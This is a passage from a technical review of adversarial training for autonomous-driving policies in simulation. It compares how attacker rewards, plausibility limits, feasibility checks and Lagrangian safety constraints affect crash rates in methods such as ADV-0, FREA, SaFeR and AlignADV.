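The adversary without a collision bonus caused more collisions than the one with it. Its strange swerving confused the ego vehicles, which hit the adversary and each other. Retraining the ego vehicles against this adversary nearly eliminated car collisions, while retraining them against the collision-rewarded adversary made car collisions more frequent. Sharif and Marijan explain that the ego vehicles mostly couldn't recover from deliberate collisions and so had little chance to learn how to avoid them.

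Another possible explanation is that the collision-seeking adversary was undertrained, since its reward was still fluctuating when its 101 episodes ended. The experiment also covered only one junction, and each retrained car faced the same adversary in testing as in retraining. The experiment shows that a collision reward can make training worse, but it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of stopping the adversary's training early.

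### How ADV-0 chooses an attack

ADV-0, published in March 2026, takes its scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded urban driving, and runs them in the MetaDrive simulator. In each scene the adversary controls one car. A network trained on recorded driving proposes possible trajectories for that car, and the probability it gives to a trajectory $y$ is the traffic prior, $p(y)$.

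The attacker looks for a new distribution over trajectories, $q$, under which the ego vehicle's return is likely to fall below a safety threshold. The limit on the attacker is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right] \le b$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the attacker drives exactly like recorded traffic and grows as the attacker favors rarer behavior. An attacker that used only the most dangerous 1% of ordinary trajectories, in their usual proportions, would have a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

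A hard threshold is difficult to optimize because most trajectories fall on the same side of it, so small changes make no difference. ADV-0 drops the threshold and has the attacker lower the return itself. It also turns the limit $b$ into a price $\tau$ on divergence, so the attacker maximizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[J(\pi_\theta, y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $J(\pi_\theta, y)$ is the ego vehicle's return when the hostile car drives $y$. The best distribution has an exact formula:

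$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\pi_\theta, y)}{\tau}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $q^*$, the objective is $\tau \log Z - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is largest when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the best choice. The attacker therefore reweights the traffic prior toward trajectories that hurt the ego vehicle, but gives zero probability to any trajectory that has zero probability under the prior.

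Computing $Z$ would require every possible trajectory, so ADV-0 draws 32 candidates from its generator and selects among them with the softmax rule

$$P(y_k) = \frac{\exp(-\hat{J}_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\hat{J}_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\hat{J}_k$ is the estimated return for candidate $k$. The prior doesn't appear because common trajectories are already more likely to be among the candidates.

The table applies the rule to three invented candidates at the left turn, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

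| Oncoming car | Estimated return | Crash probability | Chosen at τ = 0.01 | Chosen at τ = 0.1 | Chosen at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 0.9 | 0 | 0% | 1% | 32% |
| Accelerates late | 0.6 | 0.3 | Under 0.01% | 27% | 34% |
| Stops and blocks the junction | 0.5 | 0 | Over 99.99% | 72% | 34% |

At $\tau = 0.1$, the three exponentials are $e^{-9}$, $e^{-6}$ and $e^{-5}$. Dividing each by their sum gives 1%, 27% and 72%. A very low temperature $\tau$ almost always selects the worst candidate, and a high one selects nearly at random. In the paper's tests, 0.1 gave the best policies, but that value can't be carried over to another system without accounting for the scale of the returns. If the returns were 45, 40 and 38 points, a temperature of 0.1 would select the worst candidate practically every time.

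### Estimating returns and updating the attacker

Simulating all 32 candidates would be slow, so ADV-0 estimates each return geometrically. The method keeps the ego vehicle's five most recent paths through the scene and overlays the candidate on each. The estimate adds one point per metre of progress and 10 points for finishing the route, and subtracts 10 for an overlap between the two cars or for leaving the road. $\hat{J}$ is the average over the five paths. In a new scene, the ego vehicle first drives once against the recorded traffic to supply a path.

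The stored paths don't respond to the new candidate, although a real driver might brake. To check how much this matters, the researchers simulated 12,800 candidates against the reacting policy. The estimate ranked two candidates correctly 80% of the time when their true returns differed by more than 5 points, and it picked the worst of the 32 candidates in 61% of cases. The attacks it selected were almost as damaging as the worst ones found by full simulation. The ego vehicle's average return was 29.9 under the selected attacks, 27.6 under the worst ones and 43.2 under randomly chosen traffic.

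As the ego vehicle improves, the trajectories that still defeat it become rarer among the candidates. ADV-0 therefore also retrains the generator through preferences, a technique that it takes from the tuning of language models. Within each scene it pairs candidates and prefers the one that leaves the ego vehicle with the lower estimated return. It discards pairs whose returns or paths are too similar, because the estimate is too noisy to rank them. The update minimizes

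$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(y_w)}{G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{G_\psi(y_l)}{G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over pairs. $G_\psi$ is the current generator, $G_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original one, which stays fixed, $y_w$ is the preferred trajectory, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the generator makes $y_w$ more likely, relative to the original, than $y_l$. The unknown $Z$ isn't needed, because it is the same for both trajectories and cancels in the subtraction. Measuring everything against the original generator is also what ties the attacker to the traffic prior.

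These updates shifted the attacks towards rarer events. The share of generated scenes with a critically short time to collision rose from 54% to 69%, and the share with rare trajectory types rose from 14% to 25%.

### What the lower bound guarantees

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves a lower bound on the return in real traffic:

$$J_{\mathrm{real}} \ge J_{\mathrm{adv}} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\, V_{\max} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_\psi\,\|\,G_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]}$$

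$J_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the return against the attacker and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The argument is that if the attacker's traffic is close to the prior, which is assumed to be close to real traffic, then a policy can't do much worse on the road than it did in training. The proof covers only rare events that are plausible under the prior, so it doesn't apply to an event unlike anything in the recorded data.

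The bound is too loose to certify a vehicle. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction in front of $V_{\max}$ is about 140. Even a mild attacker that only leaves out the safest 10% of ordinary trajectories has a divergence of about 0.105. The square root of that is 0.32, so the bound subtracts about 45 times the largest possible return. Returns can't fall below $-V_{\max}$, so the bound excludes nothing unless the divergence is under about 0.0002.

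A second theorem, which the paper calls a safety certificate, limits the expected cost in the same way. For the same mild attacker and a maximum cost of 1 per step, its margin is about 4,500, even though the total discounted cost can't exceed 100. The theorems give a reason to pursue a high return against a plausible attacker, but the evidence that this makes driving safer has to come from the experiments.

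The paper also proves that the two players converge to a Nash equilibrium, but only for an idealized game in which each update is exact. The practical method uses sampled candidates and estimated returns, and leaves the divergence term out of the ego vehicle's objective.

### What training against ADV-0 achieved

The main experiment trained policies with six learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each, and tested them in recorded traffic and against four kinds of attacker. CAT, a 2023 method, selects attacks by their estimated probability of collision.

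| Opponent in training | Crash rate, average of five tests | Crash rate in recorded traffic | Share of route completed, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 0.320 | 0.209 | 0.644 |
| Heuristic attacker | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 |
| CAT | 0.279 | 0.183 | 0.676 |
| ADV-0 with a fixed generator | 0.258 | 0.167 | 0.683 |
| ADV-0 with preference updates | 0.240 | 0.159 | 0.710 |

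ADV-0 did best on all three measures, and its policies didn't become safer simply by stopping. The averages include tests against ADV-0's own attacks, which could favor it. SAGE, an attacker that none of these policies trained against, gives a fairer comparison. Policies trained with the full ADV-0 method crashed in 26.3% of scenes with SAGE's attacks, compared with 30.7% for CAT and 33.9% for recorded traffic. When ADV-0's generator was kept fixed, the crash rate was 27.0%, so most of ADV-0's advantage in this test came from selecting attacks by return rather than from the preference updates.

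The heuristic attacker caused the most crashes, making a trained policy crash in 69.6% of scenes, compared with 40.7% for ADV-0. But policies trained against the heuristic attacker did worse, so an attacker's crash rate is a poor predictor of its value in training.

The researchers also selected high-risk scenes from real driving logs. In versions where the surrounding traffic could react, near misses occurred in 63% of scenes for ADV-0's policies, 83% for CAT's and 90% for policies trained on recorded traffic. ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two planners that propose whole trajectories instead of controlling the vehicle directly, from 35.7% to 26.3% for one and from 39.6% to 30.5% for the other. Crash rates were still high. Even the best policies crashed in 16% of recorded scenes, which last only nine seconds each but were chosen for their difficult interactions.

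### Rewarding the whole return or only collisions

ADV-0 rewards its attacker with the negative of the ego vehicle's return, so anything that lowers the return counts as a successful attack. The paper argues that an attacker rewarded only for collisions misses other failures, such as leaving the road, and that the driving policy then learns to avoid a few kinds of crash while other weaknesses remain.

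Fan and colleagues take the opposite position with their method IGCARL, in which the attacker receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. They argue that a driving reward also covers things like speed and comfort, so a zero-sum attacker may only make the ride slow or unpleasant and never expose the dangerous weaknesses.

Of the three candidates at the left turn, the zero-sum attacker mostly chose the car that blocks the junction, which delays the ego vehicle but can't hit it. If the attacker instead applied the same rule to the crash probability, with the same temperature of 0.1, it would choose the accelerating car 91% of the time.

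Whether a zero-sum attacker prefers to crash the ego vehicle or stop it depends on how the vehicle's own reward weighs crashes against speed. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, a vehicle at 12 m/s earns 0.8 per step, or 24 over a full episode of 30 steps. If it crashes halfway through and the episode ends there, it loses about 13 points, from the crash penalty of 1 and 12 points of missed speed reward. If it is held at a standstill from the start, it loses all 24. A zero-sum attacker would therefore have good reason to stop the car instead of crashing it, so their worry about this is justified for their own system. ADV-0 subtracts 10 points for a crash, in episodes that typically earn 40 to 50, so its attacker has a stronger reason to cause one. Neither reward includes comfort, so it doesn't affect the attacker's choice.

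ADV-0 has the more direct evidence. It selected attacks by different criteria and ran them against the same reacting policies, with the following results.

| Attack selected by | Crash rate | Rate of other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the prior | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Estimated collision only | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Estimated return | 0.51 | 0.21 |

Selecting by return produced fewer crashes but uncovered more than twice as many other failures. Half of the attacker's attacks still ended in a crash, so it was not only slowing the car down.

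The effect on training matters more. Policies trained with a collision-only estimate in the preference updates crashed in 27.0% of tests, compared with 24.0% for those trained with the full return estimate, so the broader reward produced a safer driver even when measured by collisions alone. The paper gives no spread for this comparison. The collision-only attacker also used a geometric estimate inside a method designed around returns, and a collision-seeking attacker that learned to plan over many steps might have provided better training.

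Fan and colleagues don't test a zero-sum version of their attacker. Their policy does better under attack than DARRL, the strongest earlier method they tested, but the improvement can't be credited to the collision reward because DARRL's adversary also aims for collisions. The methods also differ in other ways. DARRL's adversary looks only one step ahead, and the two methods constrain the policy differently. Sharif and Marijan's results count against collision rewards, but their collision-seeking attacker may have been poorly trained.

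For traffic adversaries, the evidence so far favors basing the adversary's reward on the ego vehicle's whole return, provided that the ego vehicle's reward penalizes crashes heavily. The question remains open for observation adversaries because ADV-0 never alters what the vehicle perceives.

A decisive experiment would change only the attacker's reward, keeping the ego vehicle, the attacker's bound and planning horizon, and the training budget the same. It would try each reward with a traffic adversary and with an observation adversary, both under light and heavy crash penalties. It would then test the trained policies against held-out adversaries and count crashes, road departures and timeouts separately. If Fan and colleagues are right, policies trained against the zero-sum attacker will crash more often when a new attacker tries to cause collisions. In ADV-0's tests, the crash rate for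 one learning algorithm had a standard deviation of about 0.024 across seeds, so reliably detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about ten seeds per reward.

The experiment should include a third reward, based on the cost from the constrained formulation. This would reward the attacker for collisions and road departures but not for delay. The attacker could then find the off-road failures that a collision reward misses, and it would have no incentive to block the junction. Neither paper tested this option.

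## Keeping the adversary's attacks plausible and avoidable

The adversary needs limits regardless of its reward, because the driving policy learns nothing useful from crashes that no driver could avoid. Designers restrict the adversary with traffic rules, require its behavior to resemble recorded driving, and limit which vehicle may collide. They also restrict it by calculating whether the ego vehicle can still escape, which is the only one of these methods that addresses avoidability directly.

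### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when an obstacle blocks the whole road ahead. The car reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 7.6 m/s², the hardest braking in Fan and colleagues' left-turn model. It covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and $15^2/(2 \times 7.6) = 14.8$ metres while braking, or 22.3 metres in total. If the obstacle appears 25 metres ahead, the car stops 2.7 metres short of it. If the obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, only 12.5 metres remain for braking, and the car hits it at $\sqrt{225 - 2 \times 7.6 \times 12.5} = 5.9$ m/s.

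In the 20-metre case, the car crashes whether or not it brakes. If every crash has the same cost, braking and not braking score almost the same, so the policy has little reason to brake. A cost based on impact speed would still give it a reason, because braking reduces the impact speed from 15 to 5.9 m/s.

The policy can avoid the crash itself only by driving more slowly before the obstacle appears.

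| Distance at which the obstacle appears | Highest speed from which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 25 m | 16.1 m/s |
| 20 m | 14.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 9.1 m/s |
| 5 m | 5.7 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.6 m/s |

If the adversary is allowed to place obstacles at any distance from the car, the safe speed falls towards zero, and the car can avoid every crash only by staying still.

Avoidability also depends on the assumed driver. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the car needs 37.3 metres to stop, so the obstacle at 25 metres becomes unavoidable too. Researchers who call an attack avoidable therefore need to specify whether they assume the reactions of an ideal controller or those of the "competent and careful" human driver that regulators use as a benchmark.

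### Traffic rules and action masks

An action mask removes forbidden actions from the adversary's options before it chooses one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, applied masks to attackers in the SUMO simulator. They trained surrounding cars to crash a fixed driving policy from their earlier work. That policy had learned to evade a car braking hard ahead and crashed in only 5% of tests.

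Each attacker chooses among 23 combinations of acceleration and steering, with acceleration limited to 5 m/s². The mask removes actions that would break traffic rules or that a human driver would not take. It is also meant to exclude "malicious" collisions, but the paper doesn't define these, and the attackers earn a reward whenever they collide with the ego vehicle.

The attackers also have a soft cost, which training weighs against their reward. This cost penalizes attackers for being too mild, whereas in most constrained learning a cost measures harm. It rises when an attacker fails to respond promptly to the ego vehicle's lane change, and when the time to collision grows. When the soft cost was added to the mask, the ego vehicle's crash rate in tests rose from 52% to 75% against one attacker and from 70% to 85% against several.

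The mask doesn't show that any of those crashes were avoidable, because it checks one action by one car at one moment, and a crash can result from a series of permitted actions. For example, a car travelling at 5 m/s might change lane 8 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, and then hold its speed. The ego vehicle, initially closing at 10 m/s, needs a gap of 11.6 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so it hits the car at a relative speed of 7.4 m/s. A mask prevents this only if it includes a minimum gap for lane changes. A second attacker in the next lane can also prevent the ego vehicle from steering away.

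The Red-Team study does not report testing whether a better driver would have avoided the crashes. The rise from 5% to 85% could therefore be due to a weak driving policy, attacks too strong to escape, or both. To find out, the researchers could restart each scenario a few seconds before the crash, give a strong planner control of the ego vehicle, and report how often it avoids the crash.

Traffic rules also don't ensure that attacks are physically plausible. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *KG-ASG*, generated attacks with and without each type of limit. Without either type, 58.8% of the attacks violated the acceleration limits. With traffic rules alone, the share rose to 89.8%, because the rules allow lawful trajectories with violent acceleration. Adding physical limits reduced it to 13.0%, and in 92.4% of scenes the attacks still hit an ego vehicle that was replaying its recorded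 path. The remaining violations seem inconsistent with the paper's description of its limits as hard gates.

### Staying close to recorded driving

A designer can learn plausible behavior from recorded traffic instead of writing rules for it. ADV-0's traffic prior is learned this way and penalizes unusual trajectories. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off instead. It divides a car's possible movements into 63 levels of acceleration and 63 rates of turning, which gives 3,969 combinations. A network trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset estimates how likely a human driver would be to choose each combination next, and the attacker may use only the 20 most likely.

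Cui and colleagues varied that number. They ran each scene once with an ego vehicle that replayed its recorded path without reacting, and once with a planner that could respond.

| Movements allowed | Replayed ego vehicle hit | Reacting planner succeeded | Difference from recorded speeds (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
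| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Going from 20 to 50 movements raises the collision rate by only 3.3 percentage points but triples the difference from recorded speeds, so 20 is a sensible choice on this dataset. The method is sensitive to this limit, and lowering it from 20 to 10 removes nearly three quarters of the collisions. The designer may not know whether the excluded attacks were absurd or merely uncommon.

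An attack that resembles recorded driving isn't necessarily avoidable either. All the results in the table were obtained with an additional check on whether the ego vehicle can still escape. When Cui and colleagues removed that check, the reacting planner's success rate fell from 86.5% to 52.7%.

### Calculating whether the ego vehicle can escape

The feasible region is the set of states from which some sequence of actions still avoids a collision. In the braking example, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s is inside the region when the obstacle is 25 metres away, but outside it at 20 metres. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses this region to limit a traffic adversary, and SaFeR does the same. The mathematics comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory used to compute such regions.

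The calculation starts with a function $h$ that marks contact or near-contact:

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if every other vehicle is more than } d_{\text{th}} \text{ away} \\ M & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

FREA sets the distance $d_{\text{th}}$ to 0.1 metres and the penalty $M$ to 18. The feasibility value of a state is then

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t)$$

The maximum is the value at the worst moment of a drive that starts in state $s$, and the minimum is taken over driving policies, so $V^*(s)$ is the lowest worst value that any policy can achieve. With the obstacle at 25 metres, the worst value is 18 for a policy that doesn't brake and −1 for a policy that does, so $V^* = -1$. At 20 metres, the worst value is 18 for every policy, so $V^* = 18$. The feasible region is the set of states where $V^*(s) \le 0$.

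Traffic has too many possible states to calculate this value exactly. Running the ego vehicle's current policy in a simulator shows only which states that policy survives, and a better policy might survive more. Chen and colleagues therefore learned the value from 300,000 recorded interactions. Two driving agents each supplied 100,000 in ordinary traffic, and the other 100,000 came from runs against an unrestricted attacker.

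One network, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the worst future value after action $a$ in state $s$. If the next recorded state is $s'$, its training target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\ V(s')\}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The target carries danger backwards in time, since a state whose successors are doomed gets a high value itself. The second network, $V(s)$, has to approximate the best available action without trying new ones. It minimizes

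$$\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u > 0)\right| u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u>0)$ is 1 if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.9$, FREA's setting, actions that turn out safer than $V$ count nine times as much as actions that turn out worse. This pulls $V$ towards the safest recorded actions.

The weighted fit can still label an escapable state as hopeless. Suppose that in some state braking has a value of −1 and continuing has a value of 18, and that half of the recorded drivers braked. A plain average gives 8.5. The weighted fit gives 0.9, which is much closer to the correct −1 but still above zero, so the method labels the state as hopeless. The label is correct only if more than two thirds of the recorded drivers braked. With SaFeR's settings, $\tau = 0.8$ and $M = 16$, the share must exceed four fifths. Such errors make the attacker gentler than necessary.

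The opposite error is also possible because the minimum is taken over the ego vehicle's policies but not the attacker's. The other cars are assumed to behave as they did in the data, so a new, more aggressive attacker could trap the ego vehicle in a state that the network classifies as safe. Both methods reduce this risk by rechecking the value at every step. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the learned region changed with the training settings, which they attribute to limited data.

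### From the feasible region to an attack

FREA builds the limit into the attacker's training. When the ego vehicle's current and next states are both feasible, updates favor actions that earn the attacker more reward. Otherwise, they are meant to favor actions that bring the ego vehicle closer to a feasible state. The attacker earns reward for reaching a point on the ego vehicle's planned route where the two are likely to conflict, but gets no bonus for hitting the ego vehicle.

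SaFeR applies the limit each time the attacker chooses a movement. It predicts the next state for each of the 20 permitted movements and picks the feasible one that brings the attacker closest to the ego vehicle. Infeasible movements receive a large penalty, so the attacker uses one only if all 20 are infeasible, in which case it uses the least bad one.

The FREA experiments used road junctions in two towns of the CARLA simulator, and the same driving agent controlled the ego vehicle throughout. The "distance" columns give the gap between the two cars when the ego vehicle first left the feasible region before a collision.

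| Attacker | Crash rate, Town05 | Distance, Town05 | Crash rate, Town02 | Distance, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feasibility limit | 37.5% | 10.6 m | 30.0% | 12.4 m |
| Penalty for infeasible states | 11.3% | 9.1 m | 24.3% | 9.2 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 6.3 m | 5.7% | 4.9 m |

FREA still caused more near misses than ordinary traffic, so its low crash rate does not mean that the attacker had become harmless. The shorter distances mean that the ego vehicle could still escape until later in the encounter. They are weaker evidence than the crash rates, because the same network was used to limit the attacker and to determine when the ego vehicle had left the feasible region.

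SaFeR's two-run test doesn't depend on its own network in this way. If the planner avoids a crash, the scene was avoidable, at least in simulation. A crash doesn't prove the scene was unavoidable, since a better planner might have escaped. An attack is useful if it hits the replayed car but not the reacting one. If both runs count as the same attack, the published percentages imply that at least 62.6% of SaFeR's scenes were useful, compared with at most 52.7% without the feasibility check. The check therefore increased the share of useful scenes even though it lowered the collision rate from 82.7% to 76.1%.

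Chen and colleagues also trained new driving policies in ordinary traffic, against the attacker without a feasibility limit, and against FREA. The table gives the policies' crash rates, averaged over ten runs.

| Trained in | Town05, ordinary traffic | Town05, FREA attacks | Town02, ordinary traffic | Town02, FREA attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |
| Attacks without the limit | 17% | 36% | 40% | 79% |
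| FREA attacks | 3% | 31% | 40% | 73% |

In Town05, training against FREA improved the policy in ordinary traffic, while training against the attacker without the limit made it worse. The FREA-trained policy took longer to complete its routes, 75 seconds compared with 68, so some of the improvement may come from slower driving. In Town02, the gain was small under attack and absent in ordinary traffic. These results support avoidable attacks over unavoidable ones in Town05, but they are too mixed to show how much avoidable attacks would help elsewhere.

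### Which vehicle collides and which is at fault

With several attackers, a crash can involve so many vehicles that engineers can't tell what the ego vehicle did wrong. KG-ASG assigns one car, the primary adversary, to cause the collision. Up to two support vehicles may block lanes or pressure the ego vehicle, but they must not touch it. The method rejects any candidate scene that breaks this rule.

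Without KG-ASG's role assignment and single-collider rule, the same number of attackers hit the replayed ego vehicle in 93.0% of scenes, and 43.6% of scenes involved multiple collisions. The full method had a success rate of 92.6% and no multiple collisions, so clear attribution barely reduced the attack success rate.

But it doesn't make the crashes avoidable. The support vehicles are there to reduce the ego vehicle's room for escape, and even a single car can cause an unavoidable crash. Tests with reacting vehicles give better evidence of whether crashes can be avoided. On the first attempt, the attacks hit the most evasive of three reacting controllers in 39.0% of scenes. KG-ASG then analyzed each escape and revised the attack, for example by exposing the danger later if the car had escaped by braking early. After up to five rounds, the attacks succeeded in 53.0% of scenes. Some of the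 added crashes may reveal real weaknesses, but others may have become unavoidable as the braking margin shrank.

Identifying which attacker collided also does not establish who was to blame. In 2020, Kuutti and colleagues searched for collisions in which the ego vehicle was at fault. These crashes help with debugging because they reveal mistakes that engineers can correct. However, a search for fault misses crashes that someone else caused but the ego vehicle could have prevented. If an oncoming car drifts across the centre line 60 metres away, its driver is at fault, but the ego vehicle should still brake or move aside.

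### Choosing scenes the policy can learn from

An avoidable scene has little training value if the policy already handles it. AlignADV, the method in *From Attacks to Curricula*, searches for solvable scenes that the policy does not yet handle. Mei and colleagues call this learnability-guided.

The researchers judge solvability by running a rule-based expert driver through each attack. The expert has perfect perception and knows the other vehicles' future movements. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The researchers then retrain the attack generator with the same preference technique as ADV-0, except that the preferred trajectory in each pair is one the expert survived. If the expert fails against every candidate, the preferred trajectory is the one that let the expert get further.

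Retraining cut the number of unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks came about as close to collision as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after retraining. Even the original generator rarely produced an unsolvable scene by this test, so unavoidable crashes were a smaller problem in this set-up than one would expect from the case for the method.

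The expert's knowledge of the future makes the test lenient. In the braking example, an expert that expects the obstacle has no reaction delay and needs only 14.8 metres to stop. It can therefore stop in time in the 20-metre case, although a car with a reaction delay of 0.5 s cannot.

Next, AlignADV estimates which scenes the current policy would fail. Simulating every scene after each update would take too long, so a separate network predicts the outcome. It receives the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which the researchers call a behavioral fingerprint. It also receives the policy's intended actions at 20 moments from an earlier run of the same scene, along with estimates of how good those actions are. It then calculates a probability of success $\hat{p}$, and AlignADV gives the scene a sampling weight of $1 - \hat{p}$.

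Three scenes with predicted success rates of 95%, 50% and 10% have weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9, so training selects them 3%, 34% and 62% of the time. The system recalculates the weights every 25,000 steps in a run of one million steps. The share of episodes in which it adds new attacks rises from zero at the start to 90% by the halfway point, then stays there.

This rule gives the greatest weight to unsolvable scenes, because their success rate is zero. If 4% of scenes are unsolvable and the policy succeeds in 80% of the rest, the unsolvable scenes would take up about 17% of training. After retraining, when 0.13% of scenes are unsolvable, they would take up about 0.6%. The solvability test therefore matters much more with this sampling rule than the original 4% suggests.

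Mei and colleagues report that AlignADV needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with, based on short recorded scenes in one simulator. They also report lower collision rates and higher route completion in both ordinary and adversarial traffic.

### Do the limits hide real dangers?

Human drivers run red lights, cross solid lines and pull out without looking. If a mask prevents the adversary from doing these things, the driving policy never trains against them and may fail when it meets such a driver on the road. This is a strong objection to traffic-rule masks, and it also applies to limits based on recorded driving if the recordings contain few offences.

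It is weaker against a limit based on avoidability, because an attack can be illegal and still avoidable. FREA's network receives no map, so its attackers sometimes cross a solid yellow line or reverse for a second attempt after missing. Chen and colleagues list both as failures. Reversing into an attack is strange enough to exclude, but drivers do cross solid lines, and a policy should learn to respond when it has room.

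An avoidability check can also hide dangers if it begins too late in the scene. Suppose the ego vehicle passes a parked van at 15 m/s and a pedestrian could step out 10 metres ahead. The crash would be unavoidable from that moment, so a step-by-step feasibility limit steers the adversary away from the attack, even though a driver approaching at 9 m/s could have stopped. The feasible region shrinks as the ego vehicle speeds up, so a reckless policy faces gentler attacks and may never learn to slow down near the van. A check on the whole scene, like AlignADV's, lets the expert slow down beforehand and can keep the attack in training.

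A better default is to let traffic adversaries break rules in physically possible ways, and to test whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision from a point before it chose its speed. Unavoidable scenes can go into a separate set scored by impact speed, where a policy that brakes and hits the obstacle at 5.9 m/s scores better than one that hits it at 15 m/s. Designers should also run a sample of scenes with each limit switched off in turn and count the avoidable attacks that limit had excluded. How much those exclusions matter depends on how often real drivers behave that way, which designers must estimate from traffic data.

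## Training one driving policy under safety constraints

Limits on the adversary keep its attacks survivable, but the driving policy also needs a limit on its own expected cost. Researchers often train a policy under such a limit using a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on constraint violation that rises while the policy breaks the constraint. The method takes little extra code, but with some settings the limit has almost no effect on what the policy learns.

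### From a fixed limit to a moving penalty

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$, $C(\theta)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le d$$

Standard learning methods raise a single score by making small changes to $\theta$, so the limit has to become part of the score. The Lagrangian does this with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

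$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = J(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - d\big)$$

Suppose an opponent sees $\theta$ and then picks $\lambda$ to minimize $\mathcal{L}$. If the policy's cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative, so the opponent picks $\lambda = 0$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is just the return. If the cost exceeds the limit, the opponent can drive $\mathcal{L}$ towards minus infinity by raising $\lambda$ without bound. Maximizing over $\theta$ against this opponent therefore has the same solution as the constrained problem.

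Algorithms usually reverse the order and solve the dual problem:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. Maximizing over policies and minimizing over $\lambda$ give the same value in either order if the policy can be any random mixture of behaviors and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. A neural network can represent only some policies, so in practice the two values may differ.

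Training alternates between two updates:

1. Keep $\lambda$ constant, run a batch of episodes and change $\theta$ to raise $\mathcal{L}$.
2. Measure the cost $\hat{C}$ of the new policy and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha_\lambda(\hat{C} - d)\big)$.

The second update follows from the Lagrangian, whose slope with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(C - d)$. A small step that lowers $\mathcal{L}$ therefore changes $\lambda$ by $\alpha_\lambda(C - d)$, where $\alpha_\lambda$ is the step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty on violation. The penalty rises while the cost is over the limit and can fall once the cost is safely below the limit.

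### Why the multiplier can oscillate

Suppose that at the left turn, waiting for a large gap earns 4 on average and never ends in a crash. Turning early earns 10 but causes a crash 5% of the time, and the limit is 1%. These numbers are invented. A policy that turns early with probability $x$ has

$$\mathcal{L} = 4 + 6x - \lambda\,(0.05x - 0.01)$$

Turning early more often raises the score when $6 - 0.05\lambda$ is positive, so the highest-scoring policy always turns early when $\lambda$ is below 120 and always waits when $\lambda$ is above 120. The correct policy turns early 20% of the time, for a return of 5.2 and a crash rate of exactly 1%. But when $\lambda$ is exactly 120, every value of $x$ has the same score, so maximizing the score does not keep the policy at 20%.

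Training can therefore swing between the two extremes. Each update adds $0.04\alpha_\lambda$ to the multiplier while the policy turns early and subtracts $0.01\alpha_\lambda$ while it waits. The multiplier stays near 120 only if the policy turns early during a fifth of the updates. The crash rate averaged over training is then 1%, but each policy crashes in either 5% of turns or none. An engineer who saves the last policy has a one-in-five chance of saving one that turns early.

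Real policies change gradually, which softens the swings. Even so, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognized problem with a single multiplier. Jumping straight to the best multiplier would be worse than taking small steps, because the exact response of a standard Lagrangian multiplier to a fixed policy is "bang-bang", meaning it goes either to zero or to the highest value allowed (Yu, Song and colleagues, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

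### What convergence would guarantee

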